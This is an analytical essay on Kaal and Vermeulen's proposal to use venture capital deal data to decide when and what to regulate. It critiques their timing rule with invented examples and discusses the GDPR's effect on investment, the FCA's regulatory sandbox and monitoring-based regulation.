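# Kaal and Vermeulen's "How to Regulate Disruptive Innovation: From Facts to Data"

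## The problem: regulation that waits for facts

In *How to Regulate Disruptive Innovation: From Facts to Data*, the law professors Wulf Kaal and Erik Vermeulen argue that regulators act too late because they wait for facts, and that investment data can show them sooner where new rules may become necessary. Kaal teaches at the University of St. Thomas School of Law in Minneapolis and had earlier written about bank regulation. Vermeulen is a professor at Tilburg University in the Netherlands and co-edited *Perspectives in Law, Business & Innovation* with Kaal and others. They posted a draft online in July 2016, and the finished article appeared in January 2017 in *Jurimetrics*, an American journal of law, science and technology (volume 57, issue 2, pages 169 to 209).

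The article discusses why regulators should be proactive, when they should respond to an innovation, what they should respond to, and how. Its evidence comes from a record of American venture capital deals between 2005 and 2015. Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for a share of ownership.

Kaal summarised the article and two related works in a post for the Oxford law faculty's blog, *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data as a Remedy for Law’s Diminishing Capacity* (2016). One of the related works, *Dynamic Regulation for Innovation* (2016), is a book chapter by Kaal alone. The other, an article called *Regulation Tomorrow* that Kaal and Vermeulen wrote with Mark Fenwick, contains much of the reasoning about why facts are an inadequate basis for regulation.

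### Disruption, pacing and dynamic rules

Here, a disruptive innovation is a new product or business model that displaces established firms or upsets the rules lawmakers wrote for them. The business scholar Clayton Christensen, who made the phrase famous, used it more narrowly. In his theory, the newcomer starts outside the established firms' market, usually with a lower-quality product, and improves it until those firms' customers switch. Phones with internet access followed this path, starting as a poor substitute for laptops.

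A new business can displace existing firms without upsetting the rules, as Biber, Light and colleagues (2017) point out in *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption*. Netflix destroyed the video rental business, yet no American city or state banned it from posting DVDs to customers. Uber, however, came into conflict with taxi law almost everywhere, because that law was written for companies that dispatch cars and for drivers who work more or less full time. Biber and colleagues call this kind of conflict a "policy disruption", which arises when a new business does not fit the kind of firm the rules were designed for.

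The pacing problem is the gap between technology and the law that governs it when technology changes faster. The term predates Kaal and Vermeulen's paper. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert used it in the subtitle of a 2011 book on emerging technologies. Kaal describes innovation speeding up while American agencies take longer to make rules.

Kaal's proposed remedy is dynamic regulation, in which lawmakers use feedback to revise rules and try to anticipate problems. Kaal first developed the idea for finance in *Dynamic Regulation of the Financial Services Industry*, an essay written after the crisis of 2007. The essay depicts rulemaking as a sine curve that rises after each crisis and falls as lawmakers relax or withdraw what they enacted. The events that lead to a crisis follow a cosine curve, the same wave shifted in time, so rulemaking and danger peak at different moments.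 Dynamic elements would increase rulemaking while a crisis is still developing. The curves illustrate the idea but are not evidence for it, since crises do not arrive at regular intervals.

Kaal also gives working examples, including contingent capital securities and deferred prosecution agreements. Contingent capital securities are typically bonds that convert into shares, or lose value, when a bank's capital falls below a set level, so the bank's finances adjust without a new law. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, a prosecutor suspends charges while a company carries out agreed reforms. In both cases, somebody has decided in advance what will happen if conditions change.

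### How regulators come to wait

Kaal and Vermeulen begin with the slowness of rulemaking. Before issuing a rule, agencies have to meet heavier legal and evidentiary demands than they once did. Kaal adds political causes: gridlock between two parties, disagreement about how to update old statutes, and a habit of legislating only after a crisis. A product can change so much in the meantime that the rule is obsolete before the agency finishes it.

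After taking so long to make a rule, lawmakers treat it as final. Kaal calls such rules "stable and presumptively optimal". The financial essay gives the example of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed to make company boards more independent and audits more reliable. The law ended more than seventy years of comparative quiet in corporate governance, yet Congress overhauled the field again eight years later in the Dodd-Frank Act. The two laws addressed different problems, so the second does not prove that the first was badly made. Lawmakers also clearly do revise their work. The example supports the more modest complaint that they seldom plan for revision when they draft a law, and then need another crisis to prompt it.

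Kaal and Vermeulen use "fact-based regulation" to mean rules that regulators make after the event, on evidence that experts have already established. Such evidence is scarce when a technology is new, because few people have used it, its effects may take years to appear, and experts may disagree about which effects matter. This part of the diagnosis is now widely shared. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University's regulatory studies centre, lists low initial information as the first of four features that make emerging technologies hard to regulate, and calls the lag of law behind technology a "classic pattern".

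Established firms also influence which facts count, because they know the regulators and the existing rules fit the way they work. The paper's argument here leaves out the influence of new firms. Biber and colleagues agree that incumbents lobby and sue to keep newcomers out, but they also describe newcomers that break or ignore the law to create "facts on the ground" that force lawmakers to give way. For several years, Uber hid facts from regulators with a software tool called Greyball, which showed phantom cars to people the company had identified as local officials. If incumbents' influence is a reason to distrust established evidence, such conduct is also a reason to distrust signs of newcomers' success.

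Because they have poor facts and slow procedures, regulators believe they must either regulate without knowing enough or do nothing. According to *Regulation Tomorrow*, they usually choose caution, which protects the status quo and makes it harder for new technologies to reach the market.

Regulators have options between recklessness and paralysis. Biber and colleagues count four possible responses to a firm that does not fit the rules: block it, leave it alone, apply the existing rules to it, or write new ones. Applying an old safety standard to a new kind of taxi, for example, is neither reckless nor passive. Waiting can also be deliberate, if the regulator keeps watch and knows what would prompt action. The British report *Closing the gap* treats a "watching brief" as one of the options regulators should consider.

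### The Airbnb example

*Regulation Tomorrow* gives the example of a residency rule for the home-rental platform Airbnb, which makes the right to let a home for short stays depend on where the host lives. By the argument above, a cautious regulator produces such a rule when it has few facts. The rule restricts a new service before anyone has measured its effect on a city, and it benefits hotels.

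That reading overlooks the purpose of a residency rule. American cities restricted short lets in residential areas long before Airbnb existed, because of their effects on neighbours, and many private leases and covenants also restrict them. Federal law had also long treated owners who live on the premises differently. The Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing, exempts people who let a room in the home where they still live, under certain conditions. Congress accepted the exemption as a compromise, probably on the assumption that such lettings would stay few and small. A residency requirement draws a similar line, between a person with a spare room and a business that runs what amounts to a hotel in several flats. A city may draw that line in the wrong place, but it can tell the two cases apart without predicting the future of home-sharing.

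Missing facts were not always the main obstacle. Biber and colleagues give the example of fire safety, where everyone can agree that a guest needs a way out of a burning building. A 500-room hotel has full-time staff who can meet the fire inspector, but a homeowner who lets a bedroom for ten days a year may be at work during the inspector's hours. The standard is the same and the danger is familiar, but the enforcement method was designed for hotels. Earlier notice of Airbnb's growth would have helped by giving a city more time to find another method, but the city would still have had to work out what that method should be.

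### Facts and data

The data discussed in "How to Regulate Disruptive Innovation: From Facts to Data" are themselves facts, so the contrast in its title, and the claim in its abstract that we now live in a world of data, not facts, can't be taken literally. Suppose a fund pays $10 million for a tenth of a company that makes delivery drones. The payment is a fact that someone can check, just as they can check a count of accidents. It shows that the investors believed the company would be worth a good deal more one day.

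Kaal and Vermeulen propose that regulators move from evidence of a product's effects on people to an early indicator, investment data. Evidence of effects arrives late because the product has to be in use first. Investment records exist before most customers have heard of the product, and new deals keep adding to them. Regulators gain time, but the information is less relevant to them, because investors ask whether a company will make money and regulators have to ask whether it will hurt anyone.

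Biber and colleagues cite a field experiment by Benjamin Edelman and co-authors as evidence that many Airbnb hosts discriminate when they choose their guests, often within the legal exemption for people who let their own homes. Records of the money invested in Airbnb could not have revealed this. Researchers had to study what hosts did, and Kaal and Vermeulen consider that kind of after-the-event evidence too slow.

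In the Oxford post, Kaal claims that investment data can give regulators clues about what to regulate, when and, "to a certain extent", how. That is plausible, since a clue only has to direct attention. Kaal also makes the bolder claim that investment data can serve as an index or proxy for the need for regulation. A proxy has to rise and fall with the thing it stands for, but the need for a rule depends on harm, or on a clash with existing law, as well as on growth. For example, Netflix and Uber both grew at the expense of established firms, but only Uber set off a large regulatory fight.

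Lawmakers can also deal with missing facts without finding a better indicator. *Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?* (2019), an article in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, considers technologies whose harms nobody can foresee when they are invented. Their costs and benefits cannot be calculated, and the rules have to rest on how much uncertainty people are willing to tolerate. Legislatures exist to settle that kind of preference, so the article recommends regulating these technologies by statute. Investment data cannot settle it, because they record the risk appetite of people who stand to profit, while the public may bear much of the harm.

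### An old difficulty, and whether it is getting worse

Biber and colleagues also object to the air of novelty in legal scholarship on the platform economy, the market of apps that match riders with drivers or guests with hosts. They call this scholarship "ahistorical". The same objection applies to any claim that disruption has only now outgrown the law. Three centuries ago, companies shipped materials to people who made shoes, clothing or firearms in their own homes, an arrangement somewhat like today's platforms. Light and Ruhl (2017), in *Connecting Business Innovation to Policy Disruption*, describe the history as a punctuated equilibrium, in which bursts of business innovation occasionally unsettle the rules.

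Kaal and Vermeulen use electricity as one of their cases. Around 1900 many small companies competed to supply American cities, usually under local permits. Alternating current and large generators then let one company serve a whole city, and Samuel Insull built such a monopoly in Chicago. By the 1920s every state gave utilities exclusive territories and regulated their prices in return. This system lasted about fifty years. In the 1970s fuel costs soared, building ever larger power stations stopped producing savings, and Congress required utilities to buy power from independent producers.

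In the early 1900s Ford began to sell cars through independent franchised dealers. The dealers invested heavily in their businesses, but Ford could threaten to drop them within ninety days, and contract law gave them little protection. In 1956 Congress let dealers sue over bad-faith terminations, and states added laws that stop manufacturers from competing with their own dealers. Some of those state laws later prevented Tesla, which has no dealers to protect, from selling its cars directly to customers.

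These histories are evidence against the idea that the present is unique, but they hardly show that the law used to cope well. Ford's dealers waited decades for a remedy, which then obstructed a business its drafters had not imagined. Kaal makes much the same complaint about rules that lawmakers presume to be optimal. The main disagreement is over the solution. Kaal wants rules that change continually, while Biber and colleagues want rules that need to change less often because they are not tied to one form of business. For example, a safety duty on anyone who carries passengers for money would outlast a rule about taxi fleets, and regulators would not have to foresee the next Uber.

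*Regulation Tomorrow* acknowledges that the difficulty is old but argues that faster innovation makes it worse. Kołacz and Quintavalla take a similar view in *Law in the Face of Disruptive Technology, An Introduction*. They use the example of ancient Egypt, where better irrigation drew whole populations into cities. At that time, an improvement in farming could take hundreds of years to spread, which gave societies time to adapt.

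This version of the argument is easier to defend, and someone could test it by comparing how long a product takes to reach wide use with how long a regulator takes to write a rule for it. Kaal's general claim of exponential growth in technology does not settle that comparison for any particular industry. A medicine that needs approval before sale, for example, cannot reach wide use before its regulator acts, as an app can. Where products do spread faster than regulators can write rules, a warning that comes a year or two sooner could be valuable even if it contains no information about harm, provided that investors move before the public does.

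## How venture capital data would show what to regulate and when

Kaal and Vermeulen draw on more than 77,000 venture capital deals with more than 35,000 American companies between 2005 and 2015. A young company usually raises money in several rounds. The early rounds pay for developing a product, and the later, larger ones pay for selling it more widely.

According to the article's abstract, venture capital data can give regulators feedback on innovation trends and their risks, improve the timing of regulation, and support rules that anticipate problems. The abstract doesn't mention comparing the deals with later harm or regulation. A chart of rising investment shows where the money went, but not whether regulators would have acted any better by using that information.

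### What the deal records contain

Kaal points to commercial databases such as CB Insights, PitchBook and Mattermark, so regulators would not have to collect the data themselves. Such databases usually list each company's location, founding date and line of business, along with the date, size and type of each funding round. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) used two others, CrunchBase and VentureXpert, in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*. CrunchBase tags each company with product keywords such as "software" or "healthcare", while VentureXpert assigns it an industry.

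A regulator has to choose among these labels before counting anything. A home-rental platform could count as software, travel or property, and each choice produces a different curve. A technology that hasn't been named yet has no label, so the records may be hardest to use when early warning would be most valuable. Devins, Felin and colleagues (2017) argue in *The Law and Big Data* that people need a theory to interpret data, and that a single reading is rarely conclusive. They were writing about statistical prediction in the legal system, but the point applies equally to a count of deals.

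The entries also have gaps. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, looked up 7,929 start-ups that one investment fund had considered and set aside without detailed study. PitchBook recorded some venture capital for 47% of them, but only 30% had raised at least $1 million. Jang and Kaplan suspect that PitchBook defines venture capital broadly, and they found that it sometimes omits the amount raised. A regulator may therefore reach different conclusions by counting deals than by adding up the money invested.

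Even so, regulators have good reason to watch venture capital. *Adventure Capital*, a 2024 article in the *Southern California Law Review*, cites an estimate that among American public companies founded since 1968, those that once had venture capital account for 77% of market value and 92% of research spending. The estimate leaves out older firms and the many start-ups that never reached the stock market, so it is of little use for judging the prospects of a typical deal. But it suggests that a regulator who ignored venture capital would miss the beginnings of most large new companies.

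### From rising investment to a watch list

Kaal and Vermeulen would first use the data to list technologies and issues that deserve regulators' attention. A technology goes on the list when investment in it rises. They believe that investment data allow accurate predictions of the next "big thing", and that regulators could then avoid working on technologies that are unlikely to reach the market.

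Kaal also suggests that regulators could define the scope of a technology more accurately by looking at which types of firm attract investment. Suppose most of the investment in electric scooters goes to companies that rent them out by the minute rather than companies that sell them. A city would then have reason to consider parking and blocked pavements before standards for scooters sold in shops. It would also know which companies to consult.

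The type of firm is less useful for deciding who a rule should cover. If the city's parking rule covered only rental companies, it might not apply to a later business that lent scooters to hotel guests. Biber and colleagues trace many regulatory fights to rules that lawmakers tied to one form of business, and basing a rule's coverage on which firms are raising money this year would make more of these fights likely.

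### When to act

*Regulation Tomorrow* adds that regulators should act when early-stage investment in a technology peaks and later-stage investment rises sharply. While early-stage deals are still multiplying, companies are trying out different products and many will fail, so a detailed rule might regulate something that never goes on sale. Once investors turn from starting companies to expanding them, the product has probably settled and will soon reach the public.

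The evidence for the rule is thin. The footnotes appear to lead to a 2016 Medium blog post by Vermeulen, *Artificial intelligence, fintech, big data*. That is a reasonable place to propose a rule of thumb, but the rule still needs testing against what happened to a range of technologies.

The table below applies the rule to three imaginary technologies. All the numbers are invented.

| Deals per year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
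|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off: early-stage | 100 | 180 | 240 | 230 |
| Take-off: later-stage | 10 | 15 | 40 | 90 |
| Bust: early-stage | 100 | 180 | 90 | 30 |
| Bust: later-stage | 10 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| Developed in-house: early-stage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developed in-house: later-stage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the take-off case, the regulator should act in year four. Later-stage deals jump from 15 to 40 in year three, but early-stage deals are still growing. In year four, early-stage deals fall from 240 to 230 while later-stage deals more than double, so both conditions hold.

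The peak came in year three, but nobody could have recognised it until the numbers fell, and they have fallen by just 4%. A few deals that companies announced late could account for that drop. If early-stage deals rose to 300 in year five, the regulator would have acted on a false peak. Waiting another year would make the signal more reliable but delay the warning.

In the bust, early-stage deals collapse after year two and later-stage deals never grow much. The regulator does nothing, which saves effort if the companies close before many people have used their products. But a technology can do damage before it fails. In 2017 start-ups raised about $5.6 billion through initial coin offerings, which sold new digital tokens mostly to ordinary members of the public, and the boom faded soon afterwards. A count limited to venture capital deals would leave out such sales, although the buyers' losses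 were a matter for the regulator whether or not the industry lasted.

A large company develops the third technology itself and pays for it out of profits. The technology may reach millions of customers without a single venture capital deal. Its row shows zeros for every year, just as it would if the technology did not exist, so the regulator gets no signal.

A proper test of the timing rule would cover several dozen technologies, including failures. For each one, researchers would compare the year the rule would have triggered action with the dates of the first documented injuries, lawsuits and new laws. They would count the false alarms and misses, and check whether a simpler indicator, such as consumer complaints, did better. They would also have to use the records as they stood at the time. Jang and Kaplan raise this issue about an earlier study that relied on PitchBook, which shows current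 information about a company rather than what investors knew when they made the deal.

### How much investors know

The timing rule assumes that early-stage investors as a group can tell which technologies will grow. Jang and Kaplan's study is useful here because it covers the start-ups that a Chicago fund turned down as well as those it chose. The fund considered 8,815 deals between 2015 and 2021. It analysed 366 of the companies in detail, scored each on its team, market, product and prospects of a sale or further funding, and invested in 114. Jang and Kaplan then tracked how the companies did until March 2024.

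The fund chose better than chance. Of the companies it invested in, 32% went on to raise at least $10 million in venture capital. Among companies in its home region, the American Midwest, the figure was 15% for those it analysed and rejected, and 7% for those it never analysed. An early-stage deal raises the odds that a company will grow, but most of the fund's choices still fell short of $10 million, and only 13% reached $25 million.

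A high score for the team predicted whether a company would raise its first $1 million, but not whether it would raise $10 million or survive. The product score better predicted the larger sums. Jang and Kaplan conclude that their results are consistent with other research finding that investors give too much weight to founders. If so, some of the early-stage money in a new field reflects confidence in particular people, and a regulator who reads it as confidence in the technology will overestimate how far the technology is likely to go.

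This was one fund choosing among companies in one region, whereas a regulator would look at the total for a whole technology. Mistakes about single companies may cancel out in that total, so noisy judgments about each company could still produce a fairly steady forecast for the field. If each company in the invented example's 240 early-stage deals had a 32% chance of raising $10 million, independently of the others, about 77 would do so, and luck alone would rarely move that number by more than about fifteen.

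The calculation assumes that investors decide independently, but they watch each other. The Chicago fund analysed 13.5% of the deals that other investors brought to it, but only 2.7% of those it found itself. This was reasonable, because the deals from other investors were better on average, and half of those companies raised more than $1 million. Among the companies the fund analysed, however, those that came from other investors were less likely to reach $50 million once Jang and Kaplan allowed for other differences. The pattern fits both sensible use of other people's knowledge and herding, in which investors follow the crowd instead of their own judgment. Either way, 240 deals may rest on far fewer than 240 separate opinions. If the most respected investors are wrong about a technology, the total will be wrong too, and it will look more convincing because so many others have followed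 them.

Herd behavior could then spread to regulators. Devins and colleagues warn that relying heavily on data may produce informational cascades in law, in which each decision-maker follows earlier decisions and adds no knowledge of their own. Many agencies would presumably subscribe to the same few databases, so they might all list the same fashionable technology and take each other's interest as confirmation that it belongs there.

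### Profit and risk

Kaal and Vermeulen also hope that investment data will show the risks associated with innovation. But share prices contain the least information about harm to the public where the law has the largest gaps, because investors mainly study the risk of losing their money. They consider danger to the public when they expect the company to pay for it through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. The law often makes that likely for an established product. If existing rules don't cover a new product, the company may not have to pay for the harm it causes, in which case investors have little reason to bid less for its shares.

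Investors also have different goals. Fan (2018), in *Catching Disruption*, contrasts ordinary venture capital firms, which seek only financial returns, with large corporations that run their own venture funds. Most of these corporations also want strategic benefits, such as a connection to a company that may disrupt their industry. A carmaker might buy a stake in a battery start-up to learn about its technology, even if it expected a poor return. A simple count of deals would treat that purchase the same as an investment made because the buyer expected the start-up to succeed.

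### When the rules move the money

An indicator of the need for regulation should not change merely because somebody regulates, but investment does. Jia and colleagues found this when they studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that the European Union enacted in April 2016 and began to enforce in May 2018. Using deals from 2014 to 2019, they compared the change in the EU with the change in the United States so that a worldwide rise or fall in investment would not distort the result.

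After enforcement began, the monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63% relative to deals in American companies, and the amount invested fell by 13.15%. The estimated 12.98% fall in deals by EU investors was not statistically significant. The effects were stronger for new companies and for those whose business depended on data. The law made it unclear which products complied and what compliance would cost, and distant investors were less able to find out. Many who stayed let an EU investor lead, and the probability of American and European investors sharing a deal rose by about 37%.

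These results are a problem for the timing rule. Suppose that in year three of the invented take-off, a new law cut early-stage deals by a fifth, from 240 to 192, and they fell a little further the next year. Later-stage deals might keep rising, because older companies had already built their products. The regulator would then find the peak and the take-off that call for action, although a law already in force had caused the peak. A regulator who took the falling numbers as a sign that the technology was fading would be just as mistaken. A drop in American funding for European start-ups does not make people's privacy safer, and the deal records don't measure how much the GDPR improved it.

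Rules can also attract investment. Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales Compagnucci (2018), in *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence*, report preliminary evidence that places with more proactive rules for financial technology draw more of it. Aquilina et al. (2024), in *Navigating How State Policies Impact the Venture Capital Landscape*, found that stricter cryptocurrency rules in American states were associated with more venture capital for cryptocurrency companies.

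Aquilina et al. also raise the possibility that states passed the laws because investment was already rising. That would make the effect of the rules harder to measure, but it would be encouraging for Kaal and Vermeulen, since it would mean that some lawmakers already respond to investment. It would also make their proposal harder to test, because if lawmakers regulate wherever the money goes, investment will predict regulation even where no new rule was needed.

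### Growing before the rules arrive

Another drawback of the timing rule is that regulators wait until companies have the money to expand. An American agency that publishes a draft rule, invites comments and then adopts a final version can easily take eighteen months to two years. In the invented example, a rule begun in year four would take effect in year six. If later-stage deals kept doubling, there would be 360 of them that year, four times as many as when the regulator started.

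Some founders count on this delay. *Don't ask permission, don't ask forgiveness* quotes a 2013 talk by the technology entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who listed Uber, Airbnb and Bitcoin among the threats to Washington's power and doubted that the government could still ban what it wanted to. Srinivasan had an interest in that conclusion, and governments have banned many things since. But a company with millions of customers is harder to restrain than one with a prototype, because closing it would hurt people who depend on it. Growing fast can therefore be part of a company's legal strategy, and late-stage investors fund that growth.

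*Regulation and combinatorial innovation*, from Britain's Open Data Institute, describes the underlying dilemma. Policymakers who act early have poor evidence and may prevent benefits, but if they wait for better evidence, people and businesses will have built their habits around the technology. The timing rule has them act at a point between the two, which may be sensible for products whose faults are easy to correct. That point is probably too late for products that are dangerous mainly because of their scale or because they are hard to withdraw.

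A regulator could act sooner by responding as soon as later-stage deals first double. In the take-off example that happens in year three, which gains a year. This would cause more false alarms, since a single good year for later-stage deals can also come just before a bust. Publishing the rule would also give companies that want to avoid attention a reason to change when they announce a round or how they describe it, which they have some freedom to do.

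### Investment data as a reason to look

The best reply to these objections is that regulators need investment data only to choose which technologies to look into. A regulator who looks into a technology because investors are funding it has not yet restricted anybody, and if the technology comes to nothing, the mistake has wasted only some staff time. An official can read about a field, talk to its companies and ask which existing laws apply, all within the "watching brief" that *Closing the gap* recommends considering. A noisy indicator is good enough for this purpose. The Chicago fund's choices were about four times as likely to raise $10 million as the nearby companies it never analysed, and most agencies would welcome a list that improved their odds that much.

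Investment data also arrive earlier than some of the alternatives. *Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?* argues that courts are well placed to handle obvious risks, because the parties to a lawsuit give the judge information for free. But people seldom sue before something goes wrong. A rise in investment can prompt questions while a company is still testing its product, as long as someone who knows the field then looks for harm that the deal records don't show.

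This reply supports the watch list much better than the timing rule. An agency needs little evidence to start reading about a technology but much more to decide that this is the year to regulate it, and no study has yet shown that the two curves provide that evidence. The reply also doesn't support Kaal's hope of saving effort on technologies that seem unlikely to reach the market. That use relies on a lack of investment, which can have several causes. Investors may have judged the product hopeless, or a new law may have deterred them. A large company may also be paying for the work itself, in which case the product could go on sale to millions of people before an agency that relied on deal records had begun to study it.

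## How regulators would respond, and how they would learn from the results

A regulator that notices a technology in deal records still has to decide how to respond. This is the last of Kaal and Vermeulen's four questions, and they answer it only in general terms, by calling for proactive rules that respond to data and trends. But growth in electric scooter deals can't show whether a city should cap the scooters' speed, make riders buy insurance or do nothing.

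In *Regulation Tomorrow*, Fenwick, Kaal and Vermeulen go further, advising regulators to permit, in principle, what consumers want, prefer broad principles to detailed rules, treat each decision as provisional, and run experiments.

### Presumptions and provisional rules

Under the consumer test, the regulator lets a new product onto the market if people want it, unless there is a good reason to stop it. A strong version of the precautionary principle would instead require the company to prove that the product is safe before anyone can buy it. Fenwick and colleagues complain that regulators too often measure success by the catastrophes they avoid, which gives them little reason to let anything new through.

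Consumer preferences are poor evidence about harm to anyone else. When a flat becomes a holiday let, the guest and the host may both be delighted while the family next door loses sleep. Investment data don't measure such harm either, so a regulator who checked one indicator against the other would probably find that they agreed, but would learn nothing about how the neighbours were affected.

The words "in principle" allow the presumption in favour of a product to give way when other people suffer. But the regulator then needs evidence of that suffering, which sales figures don't contain. The test works best where the buyer bears most of the harm and can judge it, as with a disappointing budgeting app.

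The preference for principles is easier to defend. A detailed rule might require every rental scooter to carry a certain lamp, while a principle would require the company to make its scooters visible at night. The principle would still apply if someone invented a reflective frame. But under a principle, a company can't be sure in advance whether its design complies.

Courts reduce that doubt over time. *Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?* explains that a general command becomes more specific each time a judge applies it to particular facts. But when decisions pile up and overlap, people struggle to work out which one governs their case. The article recommends that the legislature then gather the rules into a code. So a principle may save lawmakers from writing detailed rules too early, but they will still have to write them eventually.

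The advice to treat decisions as provisional draws partly on the sociologist Michel Callon's idea of "measured action", in which authorities consult experts and the public, take a limited step, and leave the matter open to new knowledge. Fenwick and colleagues therefore want regulators to stop fixating on finality and legal certainty.

That certainty has some value, however. A company deciding whether to build a factory needs to know roughly which rules will apply when it opens, and Jia and colleagues' results suggest that doubt about what the GDPR required put investors off. But supposedly permanent rules are also uncertain, because Congress may rewrite them after the next crisis. A rule with a published review date and stated grounds for changing it could well be more predictable. Regulators who revise rules whenever the data change would lose that predictability.

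### Testing under supervision

Fenwick and colleagues look to the regulatory sandbox as a way to experiment. In a sandbox, a firm tests a product on real customers under supervision and relaxed rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, opened the first one in 2016. One early idea was to test automatic investment advice, which several companies wanted to do. The FCA suggested that such a firm could offer its service to a limited number of people, with a safeguard after the software gave its advice and before any transaction went through.

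The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* set out the usual terms. A test should last three to six months, the period that most participants at an FCA event preferred. It should involve enough customers to produce statistically relevant data, but the FCA sets a strict upper limit. The firm finds the customers itself, and its plan must include measures of success, a risk assessment and an exit strategy.

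The FCA's disclosure terms are narrower than those described by Fenwick and colleagues, who present disclosure as owed to customers generally. A firm must give full disclosure to sophisticated customers who have agreed to limit their claims, but it has to tell ordinary consumers about the test only if the FCA thinks the test's size or risk calls for it. Some ordinary consumers may therefore never know they took part. The FCA protects ordinary consumers mainly by making sure they don't bear the losses. They keep their right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service and to claim from the national compensation scheme if the firm fails.

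The limits on size and length also restrict what regulators can learn from a test. If a product seriously harms one customer in a thousand, a test on 500 people has about a 61% chance of finding no case. A six-month trial of a new kind of loan can show whether customers understand the terms, but little about whether they can still make the payments in year three. The FCA could allow bigger and longer tests, but each extension would expose more people to a product that nobody yet understands.

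Some banking experts told Fenwick and colleagues that sandboxes merely advertise a country's openness to technology, since regulators can usually exempt firms from rules without one. Australia, for example, has a general exemption for some financial technology, or fintech. Fenwick and colleagues answer that a sandbox also produces information and gets regulators, established firms and start-ups talking to each other. This is a good answer because a regulator may learn nothing from a firm that uses a general exemption.

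Kaal and Vermeulen also believe that sandboxes open technology to democratic supervision. The FCA's terms give little support to this, since they give a role to the firm, its chosen customers and the regulator, but not to the wider public.

### Money as a measure of success

Fenwick and colleagues tested their preference for proactive regulation by comparing fintech in twelve jurisdictions. They called a jurisdiction reactive if its regulators did nothing about fintech or dealt with it piecemeal. Proactive jurisdictions held consultations, gave companies guidance or ran a sandbox. Fenwick and colleagues then used PitchBook's records to measure yearly growth between 2014 and 2016 in the number of fintech companies receiving venture capital for the first time.

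In 2016 the number rose in six of the twelve jurisdictions. The reactive group showed signs of a slowdown, while jurisdictions that offered guidance or experiments seemed to attract more new companies. Fenwick and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

The comparison is weak because its twelve jurisdictions are split between several approaches. Each group has only a few members, so one unusual country can change the group's result. Growth rates make this worse where the industry is small, since a country that goes from two newly funded companies to four has grown by 100%. The categories are also hard to apply, because Fenwick and colleagues use one American agency to illustrate the piecemeal approach and another to illustrate guidance.

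The comparison also cannot show what caused what. As with the American cryptocurrency laws, the industry's growth may have come first, or a country may have a large financial centre that would attract start-ups anyway. In addition, the first companies entered the British sandbox only in the last quarter of 2016, when the period covered by the figures was nearly over. News of the sandbox might have encouraged investors before then, but its tests could not have contributed much.

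Later researchers had better data. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, used the fact that firms entered the British sandbox at different times. After entry, firms raised 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) also studied the British scheme but reached a different conclusion about the firms that took part. It matched each firm with a similar company outside the sandbox. The sandbox firms did better than their matches, but no better after the sandbox than before it, which suggests that they were already stronger when the FCA admitted them. The comparison of funding covered only 38 sandbox firms and 38 matches, so it could easily have missed a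 moderate benefit.

Hellmann and colleagues found more start-ups and more fundraising in an industry after one of its companies entered the sandbox. One possible reason is that other companies copy what the regulator has accepted. For instance, the FCA let an early crowdfunding platform check its investors' knowledge through short online tutorials and quizzes, so later platforms could expect the FCA to allow the same. But some of the growth may have happened without the sandbox, because the industries with sandbox firms already had an unusual number of high-growth start-ups. They made up 5% of industries in the data on new companies but contained 51% of the high-growth start-ups.

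Even if the sandbox caused all of these gains, they are gains for companies. Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) reviews ten years of experience and finds no evidence on whether sandboxes have improved regulation or whether the resulting products have benefited anyone but the firms that make them. In its own 2017 assessment, the FCA counted consumer protection as a success, partly because it had worked with firms to design safeguards, but that does not show how well the safeguards worked.

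Allen also doubts how much regulators learn. The firms in a sandbox are not typical, so regulators may learn little from a careful firm's trial about what a careless competitor will do with the same product. Close cooperation also makes it easier for officials to adopt the industry's point of view. Trials across borders have proved difficult. An international network of regulators received 38 applications for joint tests in 2020, but only two firms reached the live stage.

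Investment is a particularly bad measure of success for Kaal and Vermeulen's proposal, because they already use it to decide where to look. A regulator who relaxed a rule and then saw investment rise would have evidence that investors liked the change. But if the rule had prevented fraud, investment might have risen because fraud had become easier. To find out whether the change did harm, the regulator would have to count complaints, losses and injuries before and after it.

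### Watching a product in use

Counting those things requires monitoring reports on what a company's product did last week, rather than deal records. Regulatory technology, the software firms use to comply with rules or authorities use to supervise them, can make such reports cheap enough to send continuously. Regulatory technology is separate from the sandbox, and the law firm CMS lists the FCA's programmes for the two as different initiatives.

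A city could use monitoring to regulate rental scooters in four steps:

1. Each company reports its rides and injuries every month.
2. The city sets a threshold, say five injuries per 100,000 rides.
3. If a company exceeds the threshold, the city lowers the top speed of its scooters.
4. Six months later, the city checks whether injuries have fallen, and changes the speed limit or the threshold if necessary.

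These numbers are invented, but they show why the threshold needs care. If a company provides 100,000 rides a month and averages three injuries, it will exceed five injuries per 100,000 rides by chance in about 8% of months, or roughly once a year. A company with ten times as many rides and the same injury rate would almost never exceed that threshold. The city would therefore repeatedly punish small companies for bad luck unless it waited for several bad months or adjusted the threshold for company size.

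Kaal and Vermeulen propose only parts of this loop. They would collect investment data, and their timing rule is a kind of threshold, though it responds to money rather than injuries. Kaal's dynamic regulation adds the idea of revising rules through feedback, and contingent capital securities are a model for an automatic response. Fenwick and colleagues add the sandbox, which provides a few months of evidence from real use. But Kaal and Vermeulen's abstract and Kaal's summary contain no plan for companies to report continuously on their products, or for those reports to trigger a response.

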